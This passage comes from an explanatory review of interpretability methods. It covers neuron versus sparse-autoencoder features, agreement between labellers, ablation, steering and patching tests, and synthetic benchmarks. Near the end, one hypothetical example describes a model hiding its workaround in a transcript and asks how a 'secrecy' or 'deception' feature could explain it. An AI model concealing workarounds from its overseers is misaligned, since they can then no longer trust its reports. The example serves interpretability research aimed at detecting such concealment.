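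Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the broadest claim for neurons. A neuron in a modern language model can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata treats each side separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of these sides had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes the well-known mixed neurons in early vision models to network designs that overloaded the later layers, rather than to superposition. After ordinary design improvements, nearly all the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

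Cammarata says that the percentages shift with the threshold for counting a neuron's triggers as "one thing", and warns against relying on them too precisely. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A reader who accepts such chains could connect many unrelated things, much as Parpola's puns connected a fish to the planet Mercury. Cammarata's evidence is better than a pun, since it includes watching neurons acquire their meanings during training. To help show how much better, researchers could run a null control in which they present triggers from two different neurons as belonging to one and count how often a judge finds a chain between them.

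*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, tested labels for neurons in another Qwen model. A judge that read only a neuron's label could tell text on which the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, which is why hard negatives are necessary. In a more demanding test, an AI agent used the labels to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

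Some of the disagreement arises because a neuron can be labelled by the inputs that make it fire or by what it adds to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines what neurons add. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It fires on unrelated topics but makes the same contribution in both, and its existing automatic label doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This doesn't contradict the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, but it suggests that researchers drew too strong a conclusion from that finding.

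### What learned dictionaries still add

The two inventories overlap. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that some transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. Transcoders are relatives of SAEs that imitate what a layer of neurons does to its input. In the later layers of four Gemma models, these copies made up between 6 and 37 per cent of the dictionary and between 58 and 83 per cent of all firings.

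The copies were also the features most likely to survive a change of seed. These shares follow from the counts that Shabalin and Piotrowski give for transcoders of three sizes:

| Features in the transcoder | Copies of neurons that recur | Other features that recur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32,000 | 94% | 9% |
| 128,000 | 94% | 5% |
| 1 million | 91% | 1% |

A feature that copies a neuron is much more likely to recur than one that doesn't. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only the copies recur, but that is a little too strong. In the largest transcoder, only 1 per cent of the other features recurred, but there were so many of them that they made up about half of everything that recurred. The result also helps explain why separate dictionaries agree at all, since both can find the same neurons.

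Learned dictionaries kept an advantage over neurons on narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a unit that detected it. The passage that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase in 76 per cent of cases, while the best neuron's top passage almost never did. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when only the strongest activations were considered, but clearly harder when weaker ones were included.

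Critics have also questioned how few neurons a model uses. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92 per cent of a certain class of neurons at each point in a text, which increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai (2026), in the forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on added error to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed fell from 38 to 22 per cent as the models grew, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Following one step of the largest model would therefore require reading far more labels than the 200 neurons in the grammar experiment suggest. However, the grammar experiment tested only whether the model chose the right form of a verb, while the forum post's test covered nearly everything the model predicts. Neither test shows how many meanings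 each neuron has.

Even a perfect list of neurons would leave out part of the network. Each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. In Llama 3.1 8B, every layer has 14,336 neurons, but the stream has only 4,096 numbers to hold the results of all 32 layers. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models probably pack overlapping meanings into the stream, which needs compression much more, and not into the neurons. If so, researchers could agree to use neurons as their inventory of features and still have no agreed inventory for the stream.

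### Do readers agree about a feature?

The examiners of 1857 compared four separately written translations. The nearest recent equivalent for features was a weaker test, because the researchers separately rated existing descriptions instead of writing their own. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that describes what makes an SAE feature fire, what the feature promotes in the output, and how the two are connected. Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated the described connections for 40 features, without seeing the system's scores or each other's ratings.

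Their verdicts on whether a description was acceptable matched the automatic score for 95 and 92.5 per cent of the features, or 38 and 37 of the 40. So the two researchers must have agreed with each other on at least 35 features and at most 39. Whether this is impressive depends on how many descriptions were good. A standard correction for chance agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

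pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the two agreed on 36 of the 40, so pₒ is 0.9. If each of them accepted half of the descriptions, chance alone would give 0.5 and κ would be 0.8. If each accepted 90 per cent, chance would give 0.82 and κ would be only 0.44. The researchers' finer ratings also followed the automatic score closely, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.78, which simple leniency wouldn't produce.

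Like the examiners, these raters judged whether a description fitted the evidence and did not have to come up with one themselves. The experiment therefore supports using the automatic score in place of human judgement, but it doesn't show that two people would independently write the same label.

Two people might also write different labels that are both correct. Liu and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". One person could call it a cat feature and another an affection feature. Among the features for which the system had reliable descriptions of both what activates them and what they promote, the two descriptions had different meanings in 71 per cent of cases. People have to agree on which of the two they are describing before anyone can compare their labels.

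Liu and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol to check the judgements of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had written the descriptions and done most of the scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol rescored the descriptions from the same evidence without seeing the original scores. It agreed on 87 per cent of the pass decisions for output descriptions and 80 per cent of those for connections. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote no descriptions for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to check in return.

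A stricter design would have two models test each other's labels. Each would get different passages for feature 4,112, the invented example, so that they could not agree just because they had read the same text. Suppose one answered "cancelled events" and the other "disappointments". Each model would then write ten sentences that fitted its own label but not the other's, such as "To everyone's relief, the exam was called off" for the first and "She failed her driving test" for the second. A researcher would run all twenty through the network and judge the labels by which sentences made the feature fire. If it fired on nine of the first model's sentences and one of the second's, "cancelled events" would be the better label.

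### When agreement is worth less than it looks

The two models in such a contest could still share a blind spot because they were trained on similar data, and then neither would write the sentence that exposes a wrong label.

Agreement between two explainers can be much weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two explainers label 100 features, and each gets about 70 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right about 49 features. Both will be wrong about nine, but if each feature has ten equally likely wrong labels, they will choose the same wrong label only about once. Now suppose 20 of the features have a misleading pattern that leads both explainers to the same wrong label. Their mistakes on the other 80 are unrelated, and each still gets about 70 right in total. They will then agree on about 81 labels, of which about 20 will be wrong, compared with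 about one wrong label out of 50 in the first case.

| | Same label, right | Same label, wrong | Agreements that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated mistakes | 49 | 1 | 98% |
| 20 features fool both | 61 | 20 | 75% |

The explainers are as accurate as before and agree much more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence. A high rate of agreement between two language models is therefore hard to interpret without knowing roughly how often they make the same mistake. Researchers could estimate this by showing both models lists of randomly chosen passages. Any label the models had in common would come from shared habits, because the lists would have no pattern to find.

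Human readers can share habits too, but they differ from language models, so agreement between a person and a model that saw different passages is better evidence than agreement between two models that learned from the same web pages. A method that uses no labels, such as comparing the words a neuron promotes with the words that make it fire, would also provide better evidence.

Attempts can also seem independent when they are not. Gemma Scope is a widely used public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. One team matched features between its SAEs on neighbouring layers and reported good results. Paulo and Belrose then learned from the Google DeepMind researchers responsible for the collection that every SAE in it had started from the same seed. They think the good results probably depended on the shared seed.

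### The same feature in another network

Separately trained networks don't share a seed, but agreement between them is harder to measure. Two networks have different neurons and activations of different lengths, so researchers can't calculate the angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. They have to compare behaviour instead, for example by running the same text through both and looking for features that fire at the same places. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues that identified corresponding SAE features in language models of different designs.

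A feature that recurs in this way is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but its recurrence isn't evidence for any particular label. A hundred copies of the Phaistos Disc would show that its text wasn't a scribe's mistake, but the text would be just as hard to read. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise argue that recurrence across separately trained dictionaries doesn't by itself confirm what a feature means.

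In some of the models in Delisle and Tan's experiments, an SAE devoted a single feature to the direction in which the enormous values lie, and that feature came back in every run. The values appear in many different language models. Earlier research that Delisle and Tan cite found that they can be mostly independent of the input, and that they draw the model's attention to certain positions regardless of content. A label about the subject of the text would therefore be wrong for this feature, even though it was among the most reproducible in these experiments.

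Two networks may also share a feature because of the text they process, not because of anything they learned. Even networks with random weights retain traces of individual words, so a match on a single word is weak evidence of shared learning. A match on an idea that people express in many different words, such as a cancellation, would be much stronger evidence, especially if both features fired on the same unusual phrasings. A feature that appears in only one network may still be real. For example, a network trained mostly on legal documents could have a feature for Supreme Court citations that other networks lack.

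### Several explanations that all fit

Independent researchers can disagree about a network even when none of them has made a mistake. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found rival explanations that fitted the same network. An invented network with four neurons can show how this happens. It has two inputs, A and B, and should answer yes when exactly one of them is on. It answers yes if h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − h₄ is above 0.5, where h₁ to h₄ are the neurons' outputs.

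| A | B | h₁: A without B | h₂: B without A | h₃: at least one | h₄: both | Total | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| on | off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| off | on | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| on | on | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

One researcher keeps only h₁ and h₂, finds that the network still gives the right answer every time, and concludes that it checks for A alone and for B alone. Another keeps only h₃ and h₄, gets the same perfect results, and concludes that it checks for at least one input and rules out cases where both are present. More data can't settle the disagreement, because the table already contains every possible input. Choosing the smaller explanation doesn't help either, since each uses two neurons.

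A stricter requirement does decide it, namely that an explanation must predict what happens when somebody changes any neuron in the network, including the ones it leaves out. With A on and B off, the first researcher would expect the answer to become no if h₁ were set to 0. But the total would be 1, from h₃, and the answer would still be yes. Setting h₃ to 0 instead refutes the second researcher in the same way. Only an explanation that includes both routes meets this requirement. That explanation is longer, and in a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons, the complete explanation may be too long for anyone to read.

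Researchers can also get a single answer by adding a rule about which answers to prefer. Delisle and Tan penalised the strength of features, which made separate runs agree and barely reduced accuracy. But this agreement is weak evidence about the network, because the solutions had already fitted equally well and the rule picked one of them by convention. When they tried another rule, starting each SAE with one feature already pointing in the dominant direction, agreement rose from 5.5 to 68 per cent and the reconstructions became somewhat worse.

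*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends that researchers publish how stable their features are across seeds along with the reconstruction error, and present an SAE's dictionary as one valid approximation among several. A label can still be right within one of these dictionaries, but researchers would have to state which dictionary it belongs to. A claim about what the network itself computes would need evidence that doesn't depend on the choice of dictionary.

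## Does changing the feature do what the label says it should?

A label can predict when a feature fires and still be wrong about what the feature does, because a network may carry information that it never uses. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two numbers in an activation are always equal in ordinary text, but the output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it has no effect. More observation can't reveal this because the numbers always match, so a researcher has to change one of them and check whether the output changes.

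Researchers mostly do this in one of three ways:

- **Ablation:** they set a feature's value to zero, or to its average, on text where it fires. If the model relies on the feature there, the output should change.
- **Steering:** they raise the feature's value, often far above normal, and read what the model writes.
- **Patching:** they run the model on two inputs and copy a value from one run into the other. In an example from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, the inputs are "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If a value copied from the first run makes the model complete the second sentence with "Paris", that value matters for recalling where a landmark is.

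### Changing the feature and nothing else

An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so a careless edit changes more than the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an edit that leaves the missing part alone:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

As in the training formula, h is the activation, z is the list of feature values, and D is the dictionary. The researcher changes an entry in z to get z′, and h′ is the activation that the rest of the model receives. If the researcher changes a feature's value from 3 to 0, the edit subtracts three times that feature's direction from h.

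The simpler method replaces h with the SAE's reconstruction from the edited list, b + Dz′. This also discards the reconstruction error, e = h − (b + Dz). Suppose h is (5, 3) and the SAE reconstructs it as (4, 3), so the error is (1, 0). Feature 4,112, the invented feature labelled "cancelled or postponed events", supplies the 3. Suppose the model's score for "refund" as the next word is the second number plus twice the first.

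| Edit | Activation | Score for "refund" | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (5, 3) | 13 | |
| Remove the feature, keep the error | (5, 0) | 10 | −3 |
| Remove the feature, use the reconstruction | (4, 0) | 8 | −5 |
| Remove nothing, use the reconstruction | (4, 3) | 11 | −2 |

With the simpler method, the feature appears to cause a fall of 5, but 2 of that comes from the lost error. The null edit in the last row measures that part directly. With the error-preserving formula, a null edit returns exactly the original activation. But Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that keeping the error doesn't make an edit natural. Setting a feature to ten times its usual strength may produce an activation that no text would.

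### What the label has to predict

"Cancelled or postponed events" describes a set of inputs and makes no prediction about outputs until somebody adds one. The researcher should write down, before running anything, which outputs will change, in which direction, and which will stay the same. For feature 4,112, the list might begin like this:

| Intervention | What should change | What should stay the same |
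| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablate it on "The match was called off, so fans asked for a" | "Refund" becomes less likely | The model still expects a singular noun |
| Steer with it on "The festival in June" | "Has been cancelled" becomes more likely | The text is still fluent and about the festival |
| Patch its value from "The match went ahead" into "The match was called off" | The model continues as though the match took place | The sport and the tense |

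The rival label "scheduled events" gives different predictions. Both sentences in the last row describe a scheduled event, so patching should make little difference, and steering should promote "starts at noon" as strongly as "has been cancelled".

The last column matters because a crude edit can make "refund" less likely by damaging the model's predictions in general. A comparison with another feature of similar strength, like the matched controls in the study that tried four kinds of null, also helps rule this out.

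### An edit that works by an unused route

Even when every prediction comes true, the edit may have worked through a mechanism that the unedited network doesn't use. An earlier section gave Lamsiyah and colleagues' version of this problem. The original, by Makelov and colleagues, uses a toy network that copies its input. From an input x, it computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x). Its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third number contributes to the output, because the first is multiplied by 0 and the second, which could affect the output, is always 0.

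With inputs of 1 and 5, the hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the third number from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Now suppose a researcher patches along the direction halfway between the first two numbers instead:

1. An arrow of length one in that direction is (0.71, 0.71, 0).
2. Along this arrow, (5, 0, 5) measures 3.54 and (1, 0, 1) measures 0.71. Both readings come entirely from the first number.
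3. The difference is 2.83. Adding 2.83 times the arrow to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1, which is 5.

The output is exactly what the correct patch produced, but the third number is still 1, and the effect came through the second number, which is normally inactive.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. In their sentences, Mary and John go to a shop, John then hands something over, and the model has to say who receives it. The model prefers "Mary", and it uses the order of the names to work this out. Earlier research had found that one MLP layer contributed almost nothing to the process. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless searched that layer for the single direction whose patching most changed the answer, and did the same in the residual stream. They measured success by

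share removed = 1 − (preference for Mary after the patch / preference before)

A share above 100 per cent means that the patched model prefers "John" on average.

| What they patched | Share of preference removed | Answers that flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that later steps can read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
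| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that later steps can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer removed almost half of the preference, although patching the entire layer slightly strengthened it. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when patching left out the part of it that later steps ignore. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect under the same test, as a direction that the model uses should.

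Wu, Geiger and colleagues dispute this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that such directions are facts about how networks represent things, not illusions, and they read the 4.2 per cent as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also apply the check to the toy network's third number, which appears to fail it despite being plainly the right answer. Without the part that later steps ignore, the patch gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

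That last result depends on leaving the arrow shortened after the ignored part is removed. If the arrow is rescaled to length one, the output is 5, but it is also 5 for the misleading direction. The toy network has only one output, so only one direction in it can affect anything, and the check can't distinguish the two cases. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, and their evidence from GPT-2 doesn't depend on it.

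The danger is greatest when researchers search for a direction by its effect on the output, as Makelov and colleagues did, because this can turn up any direction that produces the right output, whatever the mechanism. SAE training doesn't search this way, but a researcher who tries thousands of features and reports the one with the largest effect is running a milder version of the same search.

### A feature that looks idle

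Ablation can also miss a feature that the model does use. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that some components of large language models are normally dormant but become active when a researcher ablates another component. Suppose component A adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a backup, B, makes up whatever is missing:

| | A adds | B adds | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
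| Normal run | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A ablated | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A ablated, B held at its normal value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row the output doesn't change, and a researcher who stopped there would conclude that A was irrelevant. Holding the backup, B, at its normal value shows that A was producing the whole score, but the researcher has to know where the backup is to do this.

Feature splitting has a similar effect. If an SAE has separate features for cancelled matches, flights and concerts, and all three respond to a passage, removing one may change little. An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence against a label, unless the researcher has also looked for other ways the model could produce the same output.

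### Labels written from the output

In the best-known intervention on an SAE feature, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) steered a Claude model with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and got responses about the bridge. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) call this a famous example in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. The intervention showed that an SAE feature could have the effect its label suggested, but one success that researchers chose to display is weak evidence about labels in general.

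Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues tested thousands of feature labels in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). They amplified each feature and collected the text the model wrote, then did the same for two other features chosen at random. A judge model read the label and tried to pick which of the three sets of text came from the labeled feature, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

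Labels based on activating passages generally did worse on this test than labels based on outputs, often by a wide margin, but they were usually better at predicting what made a feature fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote the output labels in two ways. In one, they multiplied the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for every token, which shows what the feature would promote if nothing else intervened. In the other, they amplified the feature and recorded which tokens' scores changed most.

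Combining both kinds of evidence gave the best results overall, but even the best labels matched the right text only about 66 per cent of the time for residual stream features and 45 to 50 per cent for MLP features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the test as fairly noisy, so some of the failures may come from the judge or the steering strength.

They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests:

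| Relation between the labels | Share |
| --- | --- |
| They say much the same thing | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The output label is a broader version of the input label | 23% |
| They have no clear relation | 13% |

The label for what activates a feature can fit together with the label for what it promotes. For example, one feature fires on sentences about business competition and promotes the idea of war. It helps the model write about trade wars and bidding wars, which you wouldn't guess from either label alone.

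Output labels can also help find inputs that make a feature fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that had never fired on a large collection of text and built prompts from the tokens each feature promoted. These prompts made 62 per cent of such features in the residual stream fire, and 9 per cent of those in MLP layers. But they tried up to 1,600 prompts on each feature, so we would need a comparison with random prompts to know how much the labels helped.

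### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad and colleagues gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that the feature's direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score measures how much more likely the best-placed of the 20 becomes when they amplify the feature after the words "In my experience,".

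Two features show the difference. One, in layer 8 of a Gemma model, fires on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is almost zero. Moderate steering with it has no visible effect, but strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". The other, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it makes the model write about hair, which an explainer who read only activating passages might never mention.

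Few of the 6,800 features from two Gemma models scored high on both measures. Features in the first half of each model mostly had high input scores, those in the last third mostly had high output scores, and those in between tended to score low on both. About 60 per cent of all features had an output score below 0.01. A low output score means only that the feature doesn't directly promote particular tokens. It could still affect the output through several later steps.

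### Steering against simpler methods

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAE features with other ways of making a model write about a concept. Their concepts came from existing labels of SAE features, 500 for each layer they tested. A judge model gave each response from 0 to 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

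score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A fluent, relevant answer that only partly includes the concept might get 1, 2 and 2, which gives 1.5. If the concept is missing, the overall score is 0. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-9B, with later ones from Arad and colleagues:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.08 | 1.07 |
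| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Difference in means | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| SAE features | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Prompting won easily, but this doesn't count against the labels, because prompting doesn't test what any feature does. Difference in means is a more useful comparison. It subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it, then steers along the resulting direction. In the original experiment it beat the SAE features at both layers, so these layers contained directions that promoted a concept better than the feature named after it.

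The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report for their filter is relative to the original scores. Compared with their own rerun, the filter raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered average covers only features that passed the filter, whereas the scores for other methods cover every concept. Their steering formula passes on the SAE's reconstruction without adding back the reconstruction error, which may have lowered all of their SAE scores somewhat.

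Lost reconstruction error doesn't fully explain weak steering, however. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test of steering a Llama model to answer in a chosen language. Difference in means scored 84.5 out of 100 on the activations themselves and 42.3 when computed from SAE features, even though the SAE method added the reconstruction error back. The two methods used different layers, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the SAE.

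Better labels seem to help. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, took their labels from the tags on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched a feature to a tag such as "baseball" if it fired often in posts with the tag and seldom in others, discarded features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these features scored close to LoRA on AxBench but below prompting. They also report that features chosen only for how well they matched a tag were surprisingly good at producing it. Some labels that accurately describe when a feature fires therefore also predict its effects, but we can't tell how many from this study because it kept only the best matches.

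### Predicting an effect before making the edit

Researchers often choose features by how closely each feature's activation tracks some behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features scoring highest on such measures were not the best set for steering. Features that pointed in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour could steer about as well, possibly because the SAE had split one concept among them.

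Guo and colleagues examined the same problem in four language models on eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital. They compared predictions from a probe, which uses only observed firing, with a calculation from the model itself:

α = E[Δ · ∇F]

Δ is the planned change to the activation. F is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and ∇F is its gradient, the rate at which F changes with each number in the activation. E is the average over prompts. If an edit lowers a feature by 6 and each unit along its direction adds 0.02 to F, the predicted change in F is −0.12.

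In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that an observational method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature it ranked 23rd, a much smaller edit, raised the probability to 0.403. Someone who had labelled the 23rd feature "the Turkish language" would presumably have expected the probability to fall.

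Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91 to 97 per cent of cases and the probe in 17 to 35 per cent. The probe's figure looks worse than guessing partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and the probe often predicted no change because it read only the last position in the text. The gradient's predictions were accurate for small edits but badly off for most features at five times their highest observed value.

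The experiment tested the size and direction of effects, but not whether the labels were accurate. A feature can strongly affect the answer "Turkish" for a reason its label doesn't mention.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, inferred a feature's role from the network's weights, without using any text. They compared the direction that detects the feature with the model's input vectors to find which tokens should make it fire, and its dictionary direction with the output matrix to find which tokens it should promote. They also calculated how a feature would affect the next layer's attention, the mechanism by which one position in a text draws information from others. A feature could have a precise role there without promoting any particular token, and a label based on tokens would miss that role.

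Liu and Deng found that about a quarter of features in two Gemma models promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", though the share depends on their thresholds. To check these readings, they ablated 100 such features per layer in two models and compared each with a feature of matched size that fired at the same position but had no coherent group. The coherent feature had the larger effect on its own top token in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs. Its median effect on the token's score was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

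These gaps are large, but the test was fairly easy to pass. Liu and Deng chose the token because the feature's direction pointed towards it, and ran the ablation on the passage where the feature fired most strongly. They also compared only the size of the changes, so the figures don't show whether removing a feature made its token more or less likely. The result does show that the effect calculated from the weights usually persisted through the later layers, which wasn't guaranteed.

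### What an intervention adds to a good firing label

An intervention tests whether a label predicts what a feature does to the model's output, while a firing test checks whether the label describes the inputs that activate the feature. Arad and colleagues cite work by Paulo and colleagues that found a weak negative correlation, on average, between the two kinds of evidence. A label that scores 0.9 on detection therefore gives little reason to expect that steering will produce the labelled concept. A failed intervention doesn't refute the firing label either. "Cancelled or postponed events" could still describe feature 4,112's inputs perfectly if ablating the feature changed nothing.

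Whether a label needs evidence from interventions depends on the claim it is used to support. A researcher who uses a "deception" feature to find transcripts that mention deception needs only a label that predicts when the feature fires. Someone who says that a model hid its workaround in a particular transcript because a secrecy feature was active needs to show that the feature affected what the model did. They could test this by ablating the feature on that transcript, or by patching in its value from a similar transcript without the workaround. Steering at many times the normal strength would be much weaker evidence, because it shows only what the feature can make the model do, which may differ from its effect in that transcript.

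An intervention can also test several labels together. If the labels are right, replacing a "France" feature with a "Germany" one should make a "Berlin" feature fire in a later layer. Checking the later features would also make it harder for an edit to pass the test through a route the model doesn't normally use. The main tests by Gur-Arieh, Arad, Guo and their colleagues measured only the model's text or word probabilities, so they can't show whether the steps in between matched the labels.

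## Can labelling methods be tested where the answer is already known?

Nobody has a list of what the features in a real network stand for, so researchers use firing tests and interventions to judge a label by its predictions. Decipherers could get part of such a list for a script from a biscript, which repeats a text in a script they could already read. Researchers can make their own list by building a network, or just a set of activations, whose contents they choose. They then run their usual method without using the list and compare the results with it.

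### Activations made from a known dictionary

The simplest version doesn't involve a language model. A researcher chooses a set of directions, f₁, f₂ and so on, and makes artificial activations by adding up a few of them at a time:

x = Σ aᵢfᵢ

aᵢ is the strength of feature i, which is zero for most features in any one activation. An SAE trained on these activations should end up with the same directions in its dictionary. The usual score is the recovery rate, the share of known features for which some direction in the dictionary has a cosine similarity above a chosen threshold.

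Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, made activations, each 42 numbers long, from 128 known features. Half of the activations combined three features and half combined 20. One type of SAE they trained, TopK, keeps only the K strongest features for each activation, and the researcher has to choose K. Recovery fell from 98.4 per cent with K at 20 to 23.4 per cent with K at 50, which Lamsiyah and colleagues cite as a sign of how much depends on that choice. In a real network nobody knows the right K, and Chen and colleagues considered all the values they tried reasonable guesses.

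| Similarity required | TopK, K = 20 | TopK, K = 30 | TopK, K = 50 | New method, full range of firing rates | New method, range that omits the true rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 100% | 98.4% | 94.5% | 100% | 38.3% |
| 0.9 | 98.4% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 100% | 3.9% |

The fall is steep only at the stricter threshold. With K at 50, the SAE had a direction within 37 degrees of 121 of the 128 features, but within 26 degrees of only 30. It had found most of the features roughly, with directions tilted towards something else. Such a direction can fire on inputs that belong to other features, so its label could be partly wrong even though the feature counted as recovered at the 0.8 threshold. The last two columns show results for Chen and colleagues' method, which controls how often each feature fires. It did even worse than TopK when they gave it the wrong range of rates, though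 a wide range is easier to guess than a single number.

The recovery rate also doesn't account for surplus features. This SAE had 8,192 features, or 64 for each real one. Even at 100 per cent recovery, most of the SAE's features could be duplicates or mixtures, and someone who didn't know the real features might label those just as confidently.

Korznikov and colleagues set a harder problem, in which activations of 100 numbers contained 3,200 features. When every feature was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other current types of SAE each explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one found only three. The researchers then varied the features' frequencies from about 1 in 16 activations to 1 in 300,000, which is closer to real text. All four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered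 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

Features in a real network also depend on one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built this into a set of 16,384 features, many of which can fire only when a more general one does, as "dog" implies "animal". They matched each SAE feature to the nearest known feature and compared when the two fired:

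F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the right answers averaged 0.974, so the SAEs missed some information about the features that was present in the activations. One type of SAE, which picks its features one after another, reconstructed the activations best but was poor at finding the known features.

An SAE can also misjudge which features are present even when its dictionary is right. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) found that computing feature strengths afresh for each activation was more accurate than using the SAE's encoder with the same dictionary. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* shows theoretically that SAEs generally can't recover all the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

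Artificial data can also test the substitute measures that researchers use when they don't know the answers. Song and colleagues found that agreement between training runs rose and fell with recovery of the true features, which makes agreement more useful as evidence, at least for networks that resemble their artificial one. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes using the *SynthSAEBench* data to check three standard SAE scores in the same way. None of the three measures the quality of labels. The known directions are random and don't come from text, so an explainer would have nothing to read. These experiments test whether a method finds the right features, but testing the labels requires a network whose features mean something.

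### Networks made from a written program

*Tracr* (2023) compiles programs written in the RASP language into transformers, which gives networks whose features are known in advance. For example, a program might read a string of letters and report at each position what share of the letters so far have been vowels. To do this, it has to work out whether each letter is a vowel and keep a running average. The compiled network contains both quantities in known places, so if a method labelled the vowel feature "letters near the start of the alphabet", the mistake would be obvious.

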